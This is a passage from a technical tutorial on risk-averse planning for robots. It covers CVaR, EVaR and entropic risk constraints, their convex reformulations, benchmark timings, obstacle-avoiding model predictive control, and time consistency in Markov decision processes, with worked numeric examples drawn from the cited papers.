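This condition is good for checking a plan but poor for finding one. The solver must choose t and the plan together, and the product of the two in the exponent makes the constraint non-convex. Putting s = 1/t and taking logarithms repairs this:

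$$s\,\ln\sum_{j=1}^N p_j\,e^{X_j(w)/s}+s\ln\frac1\alpha\ \le\ d,\qquad s>0.$$

Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti prove that the left side is jointly convex in w and s if every X_j is convex in w. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and replacing f(x) by s·f(x/s) preserves convexity. The resulting function increases in each cost, so it remains convex when the costs are convex functions of w. The left side is smooth wherever the costs are, and it has one extra variable, s, regardless of the number of scenarios. The work still grows with N because each evaluation sums N exponentials.

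Some solvers, especially those that also handle yes/no decisions, need a more standard form. The same constraint can then take the shape

$$\eta+s\ln\frac1\alpha\le d,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^N p_jv_j\le s,\qquad v_j\ge s\,e^{(X_j(w)-\eta)/s}.$$

The last inequality means that the triple (v_j, s, X_j − η) lies in the exponential cone, a convex set that software such as MOSEK accepts directly. This version has N + 2 extra variables, so it lacks the smooth form's size advantage.

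In both reformulations, a plan that satisfies the inequalities meets the limit, even if the solver stops before finding the best z or s. This is because any z gives an upper bound on the CVaR, and any s gives one on the EVaR. Stopping early may still lead the solver to reject a plan that meets the limit.

### Sums of independent costs

Damage often adds up over many sources, such as the trips of a fleet. If the total is X = X₁ + … + X_n and the parts are independent, the moment-generating functions multiply:

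$$E\big[e^{tX}\big]=E\big[e^{tX_1}\big]\cdot E\big[e^{tX_2}\big]\cdots E\big[e^{tX_n}\big].$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the EVaR constraint needs about n·m terms for n costs with m values each. But CVaR applies the hinge to the total cost, so in general the planner has to go through all m^n combinations of outcomes.

One calculation based on Ahmadi-Javid's work assumes 100 independent costs, each with two possible values, and a computer that does one addition in a trillionth of a second. The computer would need about 40 billion years to evaluate the CVaR expression once, but only about a ten-billionth of a second to evaluate the EVaR expression.

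That comparison exaggerates the practical difficulty. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 independent trips at full speed. Because the trips are identical, only the numbers of scrapes and crashes matter, so the planner has to consider 5,151 combinations instead of 3¹⁰⁰. The CVaR of the total bill is about 620, and the EVaR is 708. When the costs differ, a planner can estimate the CVaR by sampling. The exact calculation is intractable only when there are many costs with unrelated values.

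The example also shows that adding up independent costs makes EVaR less extreme relative to CVaR. EVaR is 1.9 times the CVaR for one trip and 1.14 times for the total of 100 trips. But the product rule requires the trips to be independent. If one miscalibrated sensor made all 100 trips succeed or fail together, the EVaR of the total would be 8,670.

### Convex substitutes for a chance constraint

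Engineers arrived at the same formulas earlier, while looking for a way to handle limits on probability. A chance constraint P(X > d) ≤ α is often hard to use directly, because the probability can take a lot of computation when α is small and the set of plans that satisfy the constraint may not be convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, replaced it with a convex constraint that is also stricter, so every plan the solver finds satisfies the original.

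Their construction starts from any convex function ψ that is never negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 beyond it. For every s above 0, ψ((X − d)/s) is at least 1 whenever X is at least d. Its average is therefore at least the probability of exceeding d, and it is enough to require

$$E\Big[\psi\Big(\frac{X-d}{s}\Big)\Big]\le\alpha\quad\text{for some } s>0.$$

When ψ(y) = (1 + y)⁺, this is the CVaR constraint with z = d − s. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other choice of ψ gives a less restrictive constraint, because any such ψ lies above a hinge through the same point, and changing s can compensate for the hinge's slope.

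With ψ(y) = exp(y), the condition becomes the EVaR constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro published it five years before Ahmadi-Javid introduced EVaR, and called it the Bernstein approximation after the mathematician whose ideas about large deviations it uses. Its bound is looser than CVaR's, but they chose it because it can be computed efficiently for sums of independent variables. They write that it is unclear how to do this for the CVaR version, even when the cost is a simple weighted sum. Their method requires the cost to be linear in the random quantities, which must be independent and have moment-generating functions that a computer can evaluate.

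Pinter had earlier used the exponential bound with s fixed in advance, which requires the ERM at risk aversion t = 1/s to be at most d − ln(1/α)/t. Nemirovski and Shapiro let the solver choose s while keeping the problem convex, which replaces the ERM constraint with an EVaR constraint.

Another substitute is to draw N random scenarios and require the plan to satisfy X ≤ d in all of them. This needs no assumptions about the distribution, but it can take many scenarios. With 200 decision variables and α = 0.01, the bound that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote requires 285,063 scenarios for 99 percent confidence that the plan meets the chance constraint. The number grows roughly as 1/α, while the size of the Bernstein problem doesn't depend on α.

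How much a convex substitute lowers the achievable objective depends on the problem. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* give an example with five variables in which ten inequalities must all hold with probability at least 0.9. The CVaR-type constraint, built from 1,000 samples, gives a plan that satisfies them with probability 0.96 on 10,000 fresh samples, so it fails about 4 percent of the time when 10 percent is allowed. The objective, which is to be maximized, is 3.60. Replacing the random quantities by their averages gives 7.98, but that plan satisfies the inequalities only 3 percent of the time.

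### Computing times

Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti measured how the two forms perform on a standard problem in finance, choosing the mix of investments with the smallest risk. Here the risk measure is in the objective, but the formulas are the same as in a constraint. They wrote an algorithm for the smooth EVaR form and compared it with two specialised CVaR methods. One works on the non-smooth CVaR formula directly, and the other solves the dual of the linear program, an equivalent problem with far fewer constraints. All ran on a laptop with 4 GB of memory, at α = 0.05. For normally distributed returns, the average times in seconds over ten random problems were:

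| Investments | Samples | EVaR | CVaR, non-smooth method | CVaR, dual linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 43 | 65 | 1,057 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 25 | 28 | 50 |
| 100 | 750,000 | 417 | 486 | out of memory |
| 200 | 50,000 | 73 | 59 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 3,160 | 360 | out of memory |

The EVaR method does best with few investments and many samples. With 15 times as many samples, it takes about 17 times as long, which fits a method that mostly adds up exponentials. With 1,000 investments, it takes almost nine times as long as the non-smooth CVaR method, but the CVaR method is then less exact. The CVaR method's average error was 0.015 for the largest problem in the table, while the EVaR algorithm stopped only when its estimated error was below one millionth.

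The speed came from the specialised algorithm as much as from the measure. On the smallest problem, with 50 investments and 50,000 samples, the algorithm took 11 seconds, while three general-purpose nonlinear solvers took between 199 and 381 seconds on the same EVaR problem. The linear programs ran on an old release of the commercial solver CPLEX, so the absolute times are a poor guide to the speed of current software.

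Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti repeated the tests with returns from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails. The EVaR algorithm ran about as fast as before. But the true EVaR of such a return is infinite, so a fast, accurate solution doesn't show that the problem was sensible.

### Planning around moving obstacles

Robot planners face a difficulty that the portfolio problem lacks, because the set of safe plans is not convex, whatever the risk measure. A robot can pass an obstacle safely on either side, but the average of those two paths may hit it.

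The 2020 planner by Dixit and colleagues was an early attempt to handle this with EVaR. It assumes a robot with linear dynamics and obstacles that are polygons, or polyhedra in three dimensions. Each obstacle may shift and rotate at random, with a finite list of possible positions and known probabilities. For every obstacle and time step, the planner keeps the EVaR of the robot's distance to the safe region at or below a small tolerance. This distance is zero outside the obstacle and equals the depth of penetration inside it. The planner optimises several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again, a scheme called model predictive control.

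The EVaR constraint is written with exponential cones, one for each possible position. To be outside a polygon, the robot must be beyond at least one of its edges. The planner therefore adds a yes/no variable for each edge, which can switch off that edge's inequality using a large constant M, and requires at least one inequality to stay on. The result is a convex problem with integer variables. Dixit and colleagues prove that if this problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step and the robot reaches its goal in finite time. The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as the model predicts.

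In the main experiment, one obstacle is in one position with probability 0.75 and in another with probability 0.25, and the tolerance is 0.04. Out of 100 simulated runs for each setting, the numbers with collisions were as follows, with the paper's confidence levels converted to tail levels:

| Tail level α | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVaR | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| CVaR | 7 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 74 |

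EVaR has fewer collisions in every column, but the choice of risk measure can't explain all of the difference. At α = 0.1, even the less likely position has a probability above α, so the CVaR and the EVaR both equal the greatest possible depth. The two constraints therefore permit the same plans, and the difference between 7 collisions and none must come from the solver or from the random runs. At α = 0.3, a robot exposed only to the less likely position may enter the obstacle by 0.048 under CVaR and 0.041 under EVaR. This difference of 0.007 seems too small to explain 17 collisions against none.

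The choice of cost also limits what the experiment can show. Penetration depth is never negative, so with a tolerance of 0, the expectation, CVaR and EVaR constraints would all require that no possible position touches the robot. They differ only because the planner allows some penetration. The survey by Akella and colleagues instead uses minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. This avoids the problem because a plan with plenty of clearance in most cases has negative costs, which can offset the bad cases.

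Anyone reusing the 2020 formulas should correct a misprint in the cone constraint, which has ln α instead of ln(1 − α). The paper's α is a confidence level, and its definition of EVaR correctly uses ln(1 − α). At a confidence level of 0.9, the misprint shrinks the KL radius from 2.30 to 0.105. The successor paper has the right term in the constraint.

In that successor, published in 2022, Dixit and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's own motion and allowed other coherent measures. With five possible disturbances per step, eight steps and six obstacle positions, the final step has 5⁸·6, or about 2.3 million, joint outcomes. The planner avoids this by replacing the sequence of disturbances with the largest one, which leaves 30 outcomes and a somewhat stricter constraint. In 50 simulations, planning one step took 6.3 seconds on average with CVaR and 42.3 with EVaR. This reverses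 the portfolio result because the problem has integer variables, so the solver must work through many versions of it, each a linear program with CVaR but an exponential-cone program with EVaR.

The CVaR planner performed similarly to a method that samples the disturbances. With 100 samples, the sampling method took 14.2 seconds per step and collided in 4 percent of runs at both tail levels tested, 0.9 and 0.1. The CVaR planner collided in 4 percent of runs at 0.9 and in none at 0.1. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that several seconds per step is too slow for a robot in motion.

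Later work tries to take the integer program out of the robot's control loop. Dixit and colleagues recommend replacing each obstacle with a flat boundary that the robot must stay behind. This removes the yes/no variables, but the planner must already have decided which side of the obstacle to pass on. The 2024 survey by Akella and colleagues treats the planner as one layer of a larger system, with a risk-aware controller below it and a separate stage that verifies the result. The reinforcement learning methods of 2025 and 2026 described earlier put the constraint into training, so the robot evaluates a learned policy while it moves instead of solving a program. Whether the robot meets the constraint then depends on how well training enforced it.

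### Common failures

The solver may report that no plan meets the constraint. The quickest way to find out why is to minimise the risk measure itself without the limit, which gives the smallest d that any plan can achieve. If that is 32 and the limit is 30, the owner has to decide whether to raise the limit. If it is 3,000, the scenarios or the units are probably wrong.

A planner that replans at every step can also run out of feasible plans halfway through a task, so the robot needs a fallback, such as stopping. In the 2022 experiments, at a tail level of 0.2, 6.4 percent of the optimisations were infeasible with CVaR and 0.18 percent with the stricter EVaR. A strict constraint early on seems to keep the robot out of places from which it has no safe next step. Tightening the constraint by lowering the tail level didn't always help. With CVaR, the infeasible share rose from 5.3 percent at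 0.9 to 6.4 percent at 0.2, then fell to 2.7 percent at 0.1.

The exponentials can overflow. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic can't represent exp(710), and a crash that costs 10,000 dollars gives exp(10,000) if the solver tries t = 1 with the bill in dollars. The remedy is to take the largest cost, X_max, out of the sum:

$$s\ln\sum_j p_je^{X_j/s}=X_{\max}+s\ln\sum_j p_je^{(X_j-X_{\max})/s}.$$

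No exponent is now above zero, and the terms that round to zero are too small to matter. Programmers sometimes cap the exponent at 700 instead, which is dangerous because it understates how bad the worst outcomes are. Keeping s above a small positive number also helps, because the best s is zero whenever the worst outcome has probability α or more.

A solver can also return a plan that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it. With convex costs and convex limits on the plan, every local optimum is also global, for both CVaR and EVaR. Obstacles remove that guarantee. For example, a solver that starts with a path to the left of a pillar may keep improving that path without ever trying the right. Dixit and colleagues describe their own solutions as locally optimal, but every one still satisfies the risk constraint, so the plans may take more time or energy than necessary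 but are no less safe. Starting from several different paths reduces this loss. A local solver may also report that a problem is infeasible when a safe path exists on the side it never searched.

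## Keeping the constraint over many steps

So far the planner has chosen a plan once, before the trip. Most robots keep choosing as they go, so a limit on the total cost has to hold over a sequence of decisions. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state, the planner picks an action and incurs a cost, and the system moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.

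With the expected total cost, the planner can work backwards. The average of X is the average, over the next state S, of the average of X given S:

$$E[X]=E\big[E[X\mid S]\big].$$

One number per state, the expected cost from there on, therefore contains everything the planner needs to know about the future. If $V_{k+1}(s')$ is the smallest expected cost from step k + 1 onwards, then

$$V_k(s)=\min_a\big\{c(s,a)+E[V_{k+1}(S')]\big\}.$$

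Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backward from the last step, without comparing whole policies. It relies on the first identity, which fails when CVaR or EVaR replaces the expectation.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway

In the earlier loading-bay example, on 4 percent of days a falling load destroys the robot before it sets out, at a cost of 100. Route A has a 1 percent chance of a crash costing 100, and route B has a 5 percent chance of a knock costing 25. With the loading-bay risk included, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 99.2 for route A and 85 for route B. Once the robot is safely out of the bay, the CVaR is 20 for route A and 25 for route B.

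Suppose that A is the faster route and the limit is 90. Before the trip, only B meets the limit. The robot leaves the bay unharmed on 96 days in 100, and if it then replans with the same α and the same limit, both routes meet the limit and it takes A. A robot that replans this way always ends up on A. The CVaR of that behaviour, judged from the start, is 99.2, which is over the limit even though every plan met it when the robot made it.

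This is time inconsistency, which means that the best plan at the start stops being the best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Before the trip, the falling loads fill 4 of the 5 percentage points in the tail, leaving only one point for route damage. Outside the bay, the planner recalculates the tail, and all 5 points are available for route damage.

### Static and nested risk

There are two ways to apply a risk measure ρ to a sequence of costs $C_1,\dots,C_T$. Static risk applies it once, to the total:

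$$\rho(C_1+C_2+\dots+C_T).$$

Nested risk, which many papers call recursive, iterated or dynamic, applies it again at every step, to that step's cost plus the risk of everything after it:

$$\rho\Big(C_1+\rho\big(C_2+\rho(C_3+\dots)\big)\Big),$$

where each inner ρ uses the probabilities given what has happened so far. Nested risk is time consistent by construction. The planner only has to put ρ in place of the expectation in the dynamic programming equation.

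The order expectation ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR holds for both static and nested risk. For static risk it follows directly, because the total is a single cost. For nested risk we prove it by induction backwards from the end, where all three values are 0. Suppose the three values are in order in every state at step k + 1. At step k, the CVaR of the step's cost plus the next CVaR value is at most the CVaR of the step's cost plus the next EVaR value, by monotonicity. This is at most the EVaR of the same sum, by the one-step inequality. The same argument shows that the expectation is at most the CVaR. Choosing the best action at each step preserves the order, since the minimum of smaller numbers is never larger.

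The numbers can be very different. One example, at α = 0.05, has 100 independent steps, each with a standard normal cost. The total cost has a standard deviation of 10.

| Measure | Static | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR | 20.6 | 206 |
| EVaR | 24.5 | 245 |

Static risk grows with the square root of the number of steps, while nested risk grows linearly with the number of steps. The probability that the total reaches 206 is about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so a nested limit at level 0.05 is almost unrelated to the worst 5 percent of missions.

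The risk envelopes explain the gap. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) translates static and nested risk into these sets of alternative transition probabilities. Under static CVaR, the product of the ratios of alternative to original probability along the whole path may not exceed 1/α. Under static EVaR, the sum of the expected KL divergences over all steps may not exceed ln(1/α). Nested risk applies these limits to each step separately. At α = 0.05, static EVaR therefore allows a total expected KL divergence of 3.0 over the 100-step mission, while nested EVaR allows 3.0 at each step.

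A planner who wants nested risk without this inflation can raise α at each step. For the normal costs, nested EVaR matches static EVaR at 0.05 when the per-step level is 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.97, which divides the KL budget evenly across the steps. For CVaR, the matching level is about 0.89. These levels are hard to guess if you think of α as a share of bad outcomes, and both change with the number of steps.

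That dependence is awkward because the number of steps is often an arbitrary software choice. If the same mission, with the same normally distributed total damage, runs on a controller that decides 400 times instead of 100, the nested CVaR doubles to 413. As Grand-Clément points out, the underlying problem is that nested risk can depend on when the costs become known, not only on the distribution of their total.

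Nested risk can also be less strict than static risk. For route A, the risk after leaving the bay is 20, so the nested CVaR of the trip is (0.04·100 + 0.01·20)/0.05 = 84, against a static CVaR of 99.2. A nested limit of 90 would allow a route whose worst 5 percent of trips cost 99.2 on average. This happens because the static envelope caps the ratio only for the path as a whole. By making a safe exit from the bay less likely, it can raise the crash probability on route A from 0.01 to 0.96, a factor of 96, whereas nested CVaR limits the factor to 20. For EVaR the reversal is small, 99.3 nested against 99.9 static. In their 2022 paper, Hau and colleagues call the nested formulation "typically overly conservative", which fits the normal costs, but meeting a nested limit doesn't guarantee meeting the static one.

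Whether to use a static or a nested risk measure depends on what the limit is for. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, point out that a static measure is often easier to interpret but may let the agent enter high-risk states, as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays under control. A nested measure discourages entry into such states at every step, which may be what the owner wants or may be too cautious. An owner who pays the total repair bill cares about the static measure. The rest of this section is mostly about planning with it.

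No choice of measure removes the dilemma entirely. Under fairly general conditions, static and nested risk agree for only the following law-invariant measures: the entropic risk measure (ERM) and its two limits, the expectation and the worst case. Of these, only the expectation and the worst case are coherent.

### Splitting the tail level

One way to plan with static CVaR is to carry the tail level along as part of the state. If the planner considers the worst 5 percent of trips, some of those trips pass through one state and some through another. Let $p_s$ be the probability of state s after the first step, and $\zeta_s$ the share of the tail that comes from it. In cost terms,

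$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_{\zeta}\ \sum_s\zeta_s\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(X\mid s),$$

where the shares add up to 1 and no $\zeta_s$ exceeds $p_s/\alpha$. For route A, 80 percent of the tail comes from the bay and 20 percent from the road, so the level on the road is 0.05·0.2/0.96 = 0.0104. The crash probability there is 0.01, which gives a CVaR of 96 on the road and 0.8·100 + 0.2·96 = 99.2 for the trip.

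This formula is exact for a fixed policy. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues used it to choose the policy as well. For every state and level, their dynamic program computes the smallest CVaR that any action can give, then combines the results with the formula. Many later papers adopted the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

In 2023 Hau and colleagues proved that the method can fail however finely the program divides the levels. The true problem is to choose a policy first and then let the tail shares take their worst values (a minimum over policies of a maximum over shares). The program reverses this order, which lets the action depend on the shares.

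Their counterexample has one step and is given here in costs, so a negative cost is a gain. The system starts in state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.5 each, and α is 0.5. State 2 always costs −10. In state 1, a risky action costs 50 with probability 0.4 and −100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action costs 0. With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes all cost 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half consists of the 50s (probability 0.2) and some of the −10s (probability 0.3), so the CVaR is (0.2·50 − 0.3·10)/0.5 = 14. The safe action therefore gives the smallest achievable CVaR, which is 0.

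The dynamic program looks at each possible share of the tail that comes from state 1:

| Share of the tail from state 1 | Risky action | Safe action | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | −40 | 0 | −40 |

The risky action is worst at a share of 0.4, and the safe action is worst at a share of 1. At every share, one of the two actions looks good, so the largest value in the last column is −4. No policy achieves −4, because the robot has to choose an action without knowing which share will be the worst.

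Swapping the order can lower the computed risk but never raise it, which makes the mistake dangerous for a safety constraint. With a limit of −2, the program would accept a plan even though no plan meets the limit.

The program can also choose the wrong action. In a second example, again with α = 0.5, it computes a gain of 100 but picks an action whose true CVaR is a gain of 0. A third action, which it never picks at any level, would give a gain of 50. Hau and colleagues show that the loss from this error can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any α between 0 and 1. They suspect that the error went unnoticed because the formula works when the policy is fixed.

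A similar formula for EVaR, which Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai published in 2022, is wrong even for a fixed policy. It replaces CVaR with EVaR but keeps the CVaR levels $\alpha\zeta_s/p_s$. Since a level can't be above 1, this caps each state's share at $p_s/\alpha$, a limit that applies to CVaR but not to EVaR. For a cost that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is revealed by the first state, the formula at α = 0.75 gives 0.67, which is the CVaR, while the EVaR is 0.86.

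Hau and colleagues replace it with a correct formula. The KL divergence between two distributions over paths is the divergence over first states plus the average divergence of what follows, so the budget ln(1/α) can pay for both. Each state gets its own level $\alpha_s$, and the shares and levels must satisfy

$$\sum_s\zeta_s\Big(\ln\frac{\zeta_s}{p_s}+\ln\frac1{\alpha_s}\Big)\le\ln\frac1\alpha.$$

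The corrected formula evaluates a fixed policy exactly. But EVaR is still a maximum over shares and levels, so using the formula to choose a policy has the same problem as with CVaR.

A planner can satisfy a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint, which keeps P(X > d) at or below α, by dividing α among the states and requiring each state to stay within its share. The planner chooses both the policy and the division, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. A dynamic program over states and levels is therefore correct for VaR if it handles ties between quantiles carefully. This is one practical advantage of an ordinary chance constraint over the stricter measures.

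### Carrying the damage so far

Static CVaR can still be minimised exactly by another route, which uses the formula with the threshold z:

$$\min_\pi\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X_\pi)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac1\alpha\min_\pi E\big[(X_\pi-z)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here the planner minimises over both the policy and z, so the order of the two minimisations doesn't matter. For a fixed z, it minimises an expectation, which dynamic programming can do once the state includes the damage so far. The planner repeats this for different values of z and keeps the best result. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexamples do not affect methods of this kind.

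A replanning robot also stays within the original limit of 90 if it keeps its threshold z and its remaining allowance instead of starting again with α and d. Route B meets the limit with z = 25, because its expected excess over 25 is 0.04·75 = 3 and the constraint allows 0.05·(90 − 25) = 3.25. After a safe exit from the bay, the unused 0.25 amounts to 0.25/0.96 ≈ 0.26 per surviving trip. Route A has an expected excess of 0.01·75 = 0.75, so the robot may not switch to it.

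This method needs a larger state because it must track the damage so far, which can take many values. Hau and colleagues note that researchers have considered it inefficient for that reason. For a robot that can have only a few kinds of accident, each causing a fixed amount of damage, the extra computation may be manageable.

### Why ERM splits and how EVaR uses it

ERM does not need the damage so far, because an exponential turns sums into products. Conditioning on the next state S gives

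$$E\big[e^{tX}\big]=E\Big[E\big[e^{tX}\mid S\big]\Big]=E\big[e^{t\,\text{ERM}_t(X\mid S)}\big].$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by t,

$$\text{ERM}_t(X)=\text{ERM}_t\big(\text{ERM}_t(X\mid S)\big).$$

So static and nested ERM are the same number. For the 100 normal steps both equal 50t. The dynamic programming equation becomes

$$V_k(s)=\min_a\big\{c(s,a)+\text{ERM}_t\big(V_{k+1}(S')\big)\big\}.$$

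In the loading-bay example, an ERM planner with t below 0.0056 prefers route A, and one with a larger t prefers B. Each planner has the same preference before and after the robot leaves the bay.

EVaR is the smallest value of ERM plus ln(1/α)/t, so minimising it over policies means minimising over two things at once:

$$\min_\pi\text{EVaR}_\alpha(X_\pi)=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\min_\pi\text{ERM}_t(X_\pi)+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{t}\Big\}.$$

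Choosing the route and choosing t are again both minimisations, so swapping their order does not change the result. The planner solves one ERM problem for each t, adds ln(1/α)/t and takes the smallest result. For the whole trip from the loading bay at α = 0.05, the best t is about 0.07, which gives route B and an EVaR of 97.2. The robot should then keep that t until the end of the trip. If it recomputes t halfway, time inconsistency can return, because EVaR has no identity like the one above.

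In 2022 Hau and colleagues turned this into an algorithm with an error bound. The expression in braces, as a function of t, can have several local minima, so they search a grid. The grid points are t = ln(1/α)/(kδ) for k = 1, 2, and so on up to K, together with the worst case, where t is infinite. At the k-th point the added term is exactly kδ. The resulting policy is within δ of the best EVaR if

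$$K\ \ge\ \frac{R}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{8}},$$

where R bounds the range of the total cost. With α = 0.05, a range of 100 and an error of at most 1, 62 ERM problems and the worst case are enough. The best EVaR policy is always a best ERM policy for some t, so it needs neither randomness nor memory of past damage.

Many MDPs discount costs, multiplying the cost at step k by $\gamma^k$ with γ slightly below 1, so that distant costs count for less and an endless sequence has a finite total. Because ERM is not positively homogeneous, pulling out a factor γ also multiplies t by γ. The planner must therefore use $t\gamma^k$ at step k, which makes the robot less risk-averse as time passes, and the best policy depends on the time as well as the state. Hau and colleagues plan exactly for the first T′ steps and then switch to the policy with the lowest expected cost. The resulting loss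 shrinks like $\gamma^{2T'}$, compared with $\gamma^{T'}$ for switching to an arbitrary policy. With γ = 0.95 and T′ = 50, these factors are 0.006 and 0.077.

They tested the EVaR algorithm on three simulated problems with rewards, where higher is better, and compared the EVaR at a tail level of 0.01:

| Method | River swim | Population control | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM grid, t shrinking with time | 50 | −7020 | 294 |
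| Same equations with t held constant | 50 | −8291 | 290 |
| Chow's tail-level decomposition | 23 | −7238 | 290 |

The method in the first row should do best on EVaR, since it is the only one that targets it. Hau and colleagues found that it also beat the other methods on CVaR and VaR in the two problems they plotted. The second row shows that forgetting to shrink t can make the result much worse.

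If the process is certain to stop eventually, discounting may be unnecessary. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) proves that, for both ERM and EVaR, the undiscounted problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the state, whether the rewards are positive, negative or mixed. Value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming can compute it. However, the ERM can be infinite. Suppose a stuck robot tries to free itself once a minute until it succeeds, and each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.1. The ERM of the total cost is infinite for every t of 0.106 or more, because the probability of a long delay shrinks more slowly than its exponential weight grows. The EVaR at α = 0.05 is still finite because its formula can use a smaller t. It is 55, compared with a CVaR of 38.4 and an expected total of 10.

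### All the ERM plans at once

A fine grid wastes computation, because neighbouring values of t usually lead to the same policy. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Alexandre Marthe and colleagues compute every policy that is optimal for some t, a finite set they call the optimality front. In the loading-bay example, the front consists of A and B, with one breakpoint at t = 0.0056.

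Their algorithm works backwards through the time steps, keeping the whole distribution of the future reward for each state. At a given value of the ERM parameter t, it measures how much worse the second-best action is than the best. It uses this gap to find an interval around t in which the best action can't change, then jumps to the end of that interval. Near a breakpoint, where the best action changes, the gap shrinks to zero, so the algorithm moves t in small fixed increments until the action switches. In the tests it needed up to 15 times fewer ERM evaluations than a uniform grid of the same accuracy.

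The front is useful for other measures too. Nothing forces the planner to choose the policy with the best EVaR. The planner can compute the CVaR, or the probability of a very bad total, for each member of the front and choose directly. Marthe and colleagues tried this on a shop that can stock ten items and reorders over ten periods. The front contained 20 policies. These are rewards, so a higher CVaR is better:

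| Policy | CVaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.1 | Probability of earning at most a quarter of the best mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member of the front | 32.54 | 35.56 | 0.0000126 |
| Chosen through the Chernoff bound | 32.28 | 35.46 | 0.0000233 |
| Highest expected reward | 31.45 | 34.68 | 0.000111 |
| Nested measure | 30.00 | 33.80 | 0.00154 |
| True optimum | not given | not given | 0.00000063 |

For the CVaR columns, using the Chernoff bound means choosing the policy with the best EVaR. That policy comes within one percent of the best member of the front, so EVaR approximates CVaR reasonably well here. The nested policies did worse than ignoring risk. When the threshold was half the best mean instead of a quarter, the nested policy was certain to fall below it.

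In the last row, the lowest achievable probability is 20 times smaller than any on the front, because the policy that achieves it remembers how much the shop has earned so far. At half the best mean, it is still about four times smaller. ERM policies ignore past earnings, which makes them easy to compute, but remembering past earnings helps a great deal when rewards are large, noisy and frequent. Marthe and colleagues found that the gap can become insignificant in problems with a distant goal and few rewards along the way.

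### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

All these methods assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. If the planner instead has a probability distribution over possible models, the simplest case is that a new model is drawn from that distribution at every step. Hau and colleagues show that in this case, applying ERM or EVaR to the total reward, with both the model and the transitions treated as random, gives the same answer as planning with the average transition probabilities.

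Another approach is to compute the expected total under each model and apply the risk measure only to the uncertainty about the model. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) find that, among law-invariant measures that satisfy a few basic conditions, only the expectation, the worst case and the best case allow dynamic programming in this setting. This excludes even ERM. They suggest enlarging the state, improving the policy directly by gradient descent, or using nested measures, which are not law-invariant.

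If the planner has to learn the probabilities from samples, risk aversion makes learning much slower. Mortensen and Talebi studied an agent that can query a simulator for any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for each pair, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solves the nested ERM problem as if they were exact. The rewards lie between 0 and 1. For S states, A actions, risk aversion t and error ε, and ignoring logarithms, the number of samples needed to learn the value of every action compares as follows:

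| Result | Samples |
|---|---|
| Expected reward, known optimal rate | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) |
| Nested ERM, enough samples (2025) | SA·exp(2t/(1 − γ)) / (ε²t²(1 − γ)²) |
| Nested ERM, enough samples (2026) | SA·exp(t/(1 − γ)) / (ε²t²(1 − γ)²) |
| Nested ERM, necessary in the worst case (2025) | SA·exp(t/(1 − γ)) / (ε²t²) |

The third row comes from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026), which analyses the same algorithm more carefully. With γ = 0.99 and t = 0.1, the exponent t/(1 − γ) is 10, so the improvement divides the guaranteed number of samples by exp(10), or about 22,000. The last two rows still differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², here 10,000. There is a further gap of at most the same factor for learning a good policy, and not just the values.

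The exponential can't be avoided. A total reward that falls short by the full 1/(1 − γ) has a weight of exp(t/(1 − γ)) in the ERM, so it matters even if its probability is only exp(−t/(1 − γ)). The agent has to draw about exp(t/(1 − γ)) samples to see it once. With t = 0.5 instead of 0.1, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹, more samples than any simulator can produce. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (November 2026) extends the analysis to agents that must learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and also proves a lower bound on the samples needed.

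These bounds do not transfer directly to static EVaR because, with discounting, nested ERM applies the same t at every step, while in static ERM t shrinks from step to step. But both put exponential weight on rare outcomes, so the same difficulty should appear whenever the best t for EVaR is large compared with 1 divided by the range of the total.

### EVaR in the constraint

The ERM method minimises EVaR, but a planner with a safety limit needs the shortest travel time among policies whose EVaR is at most d.

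For the constrained problem, the planner can again fix t. For each t on a grid, it minimises the expected time subject to $E[e^{t(X-d)}]\le\alpha$, the form of the EVaR limit used earlier. It then keeps the fastest of these plans. A coarse grid can make the robot slower than necessary, but any plan found this way still meets the EVaR limit.

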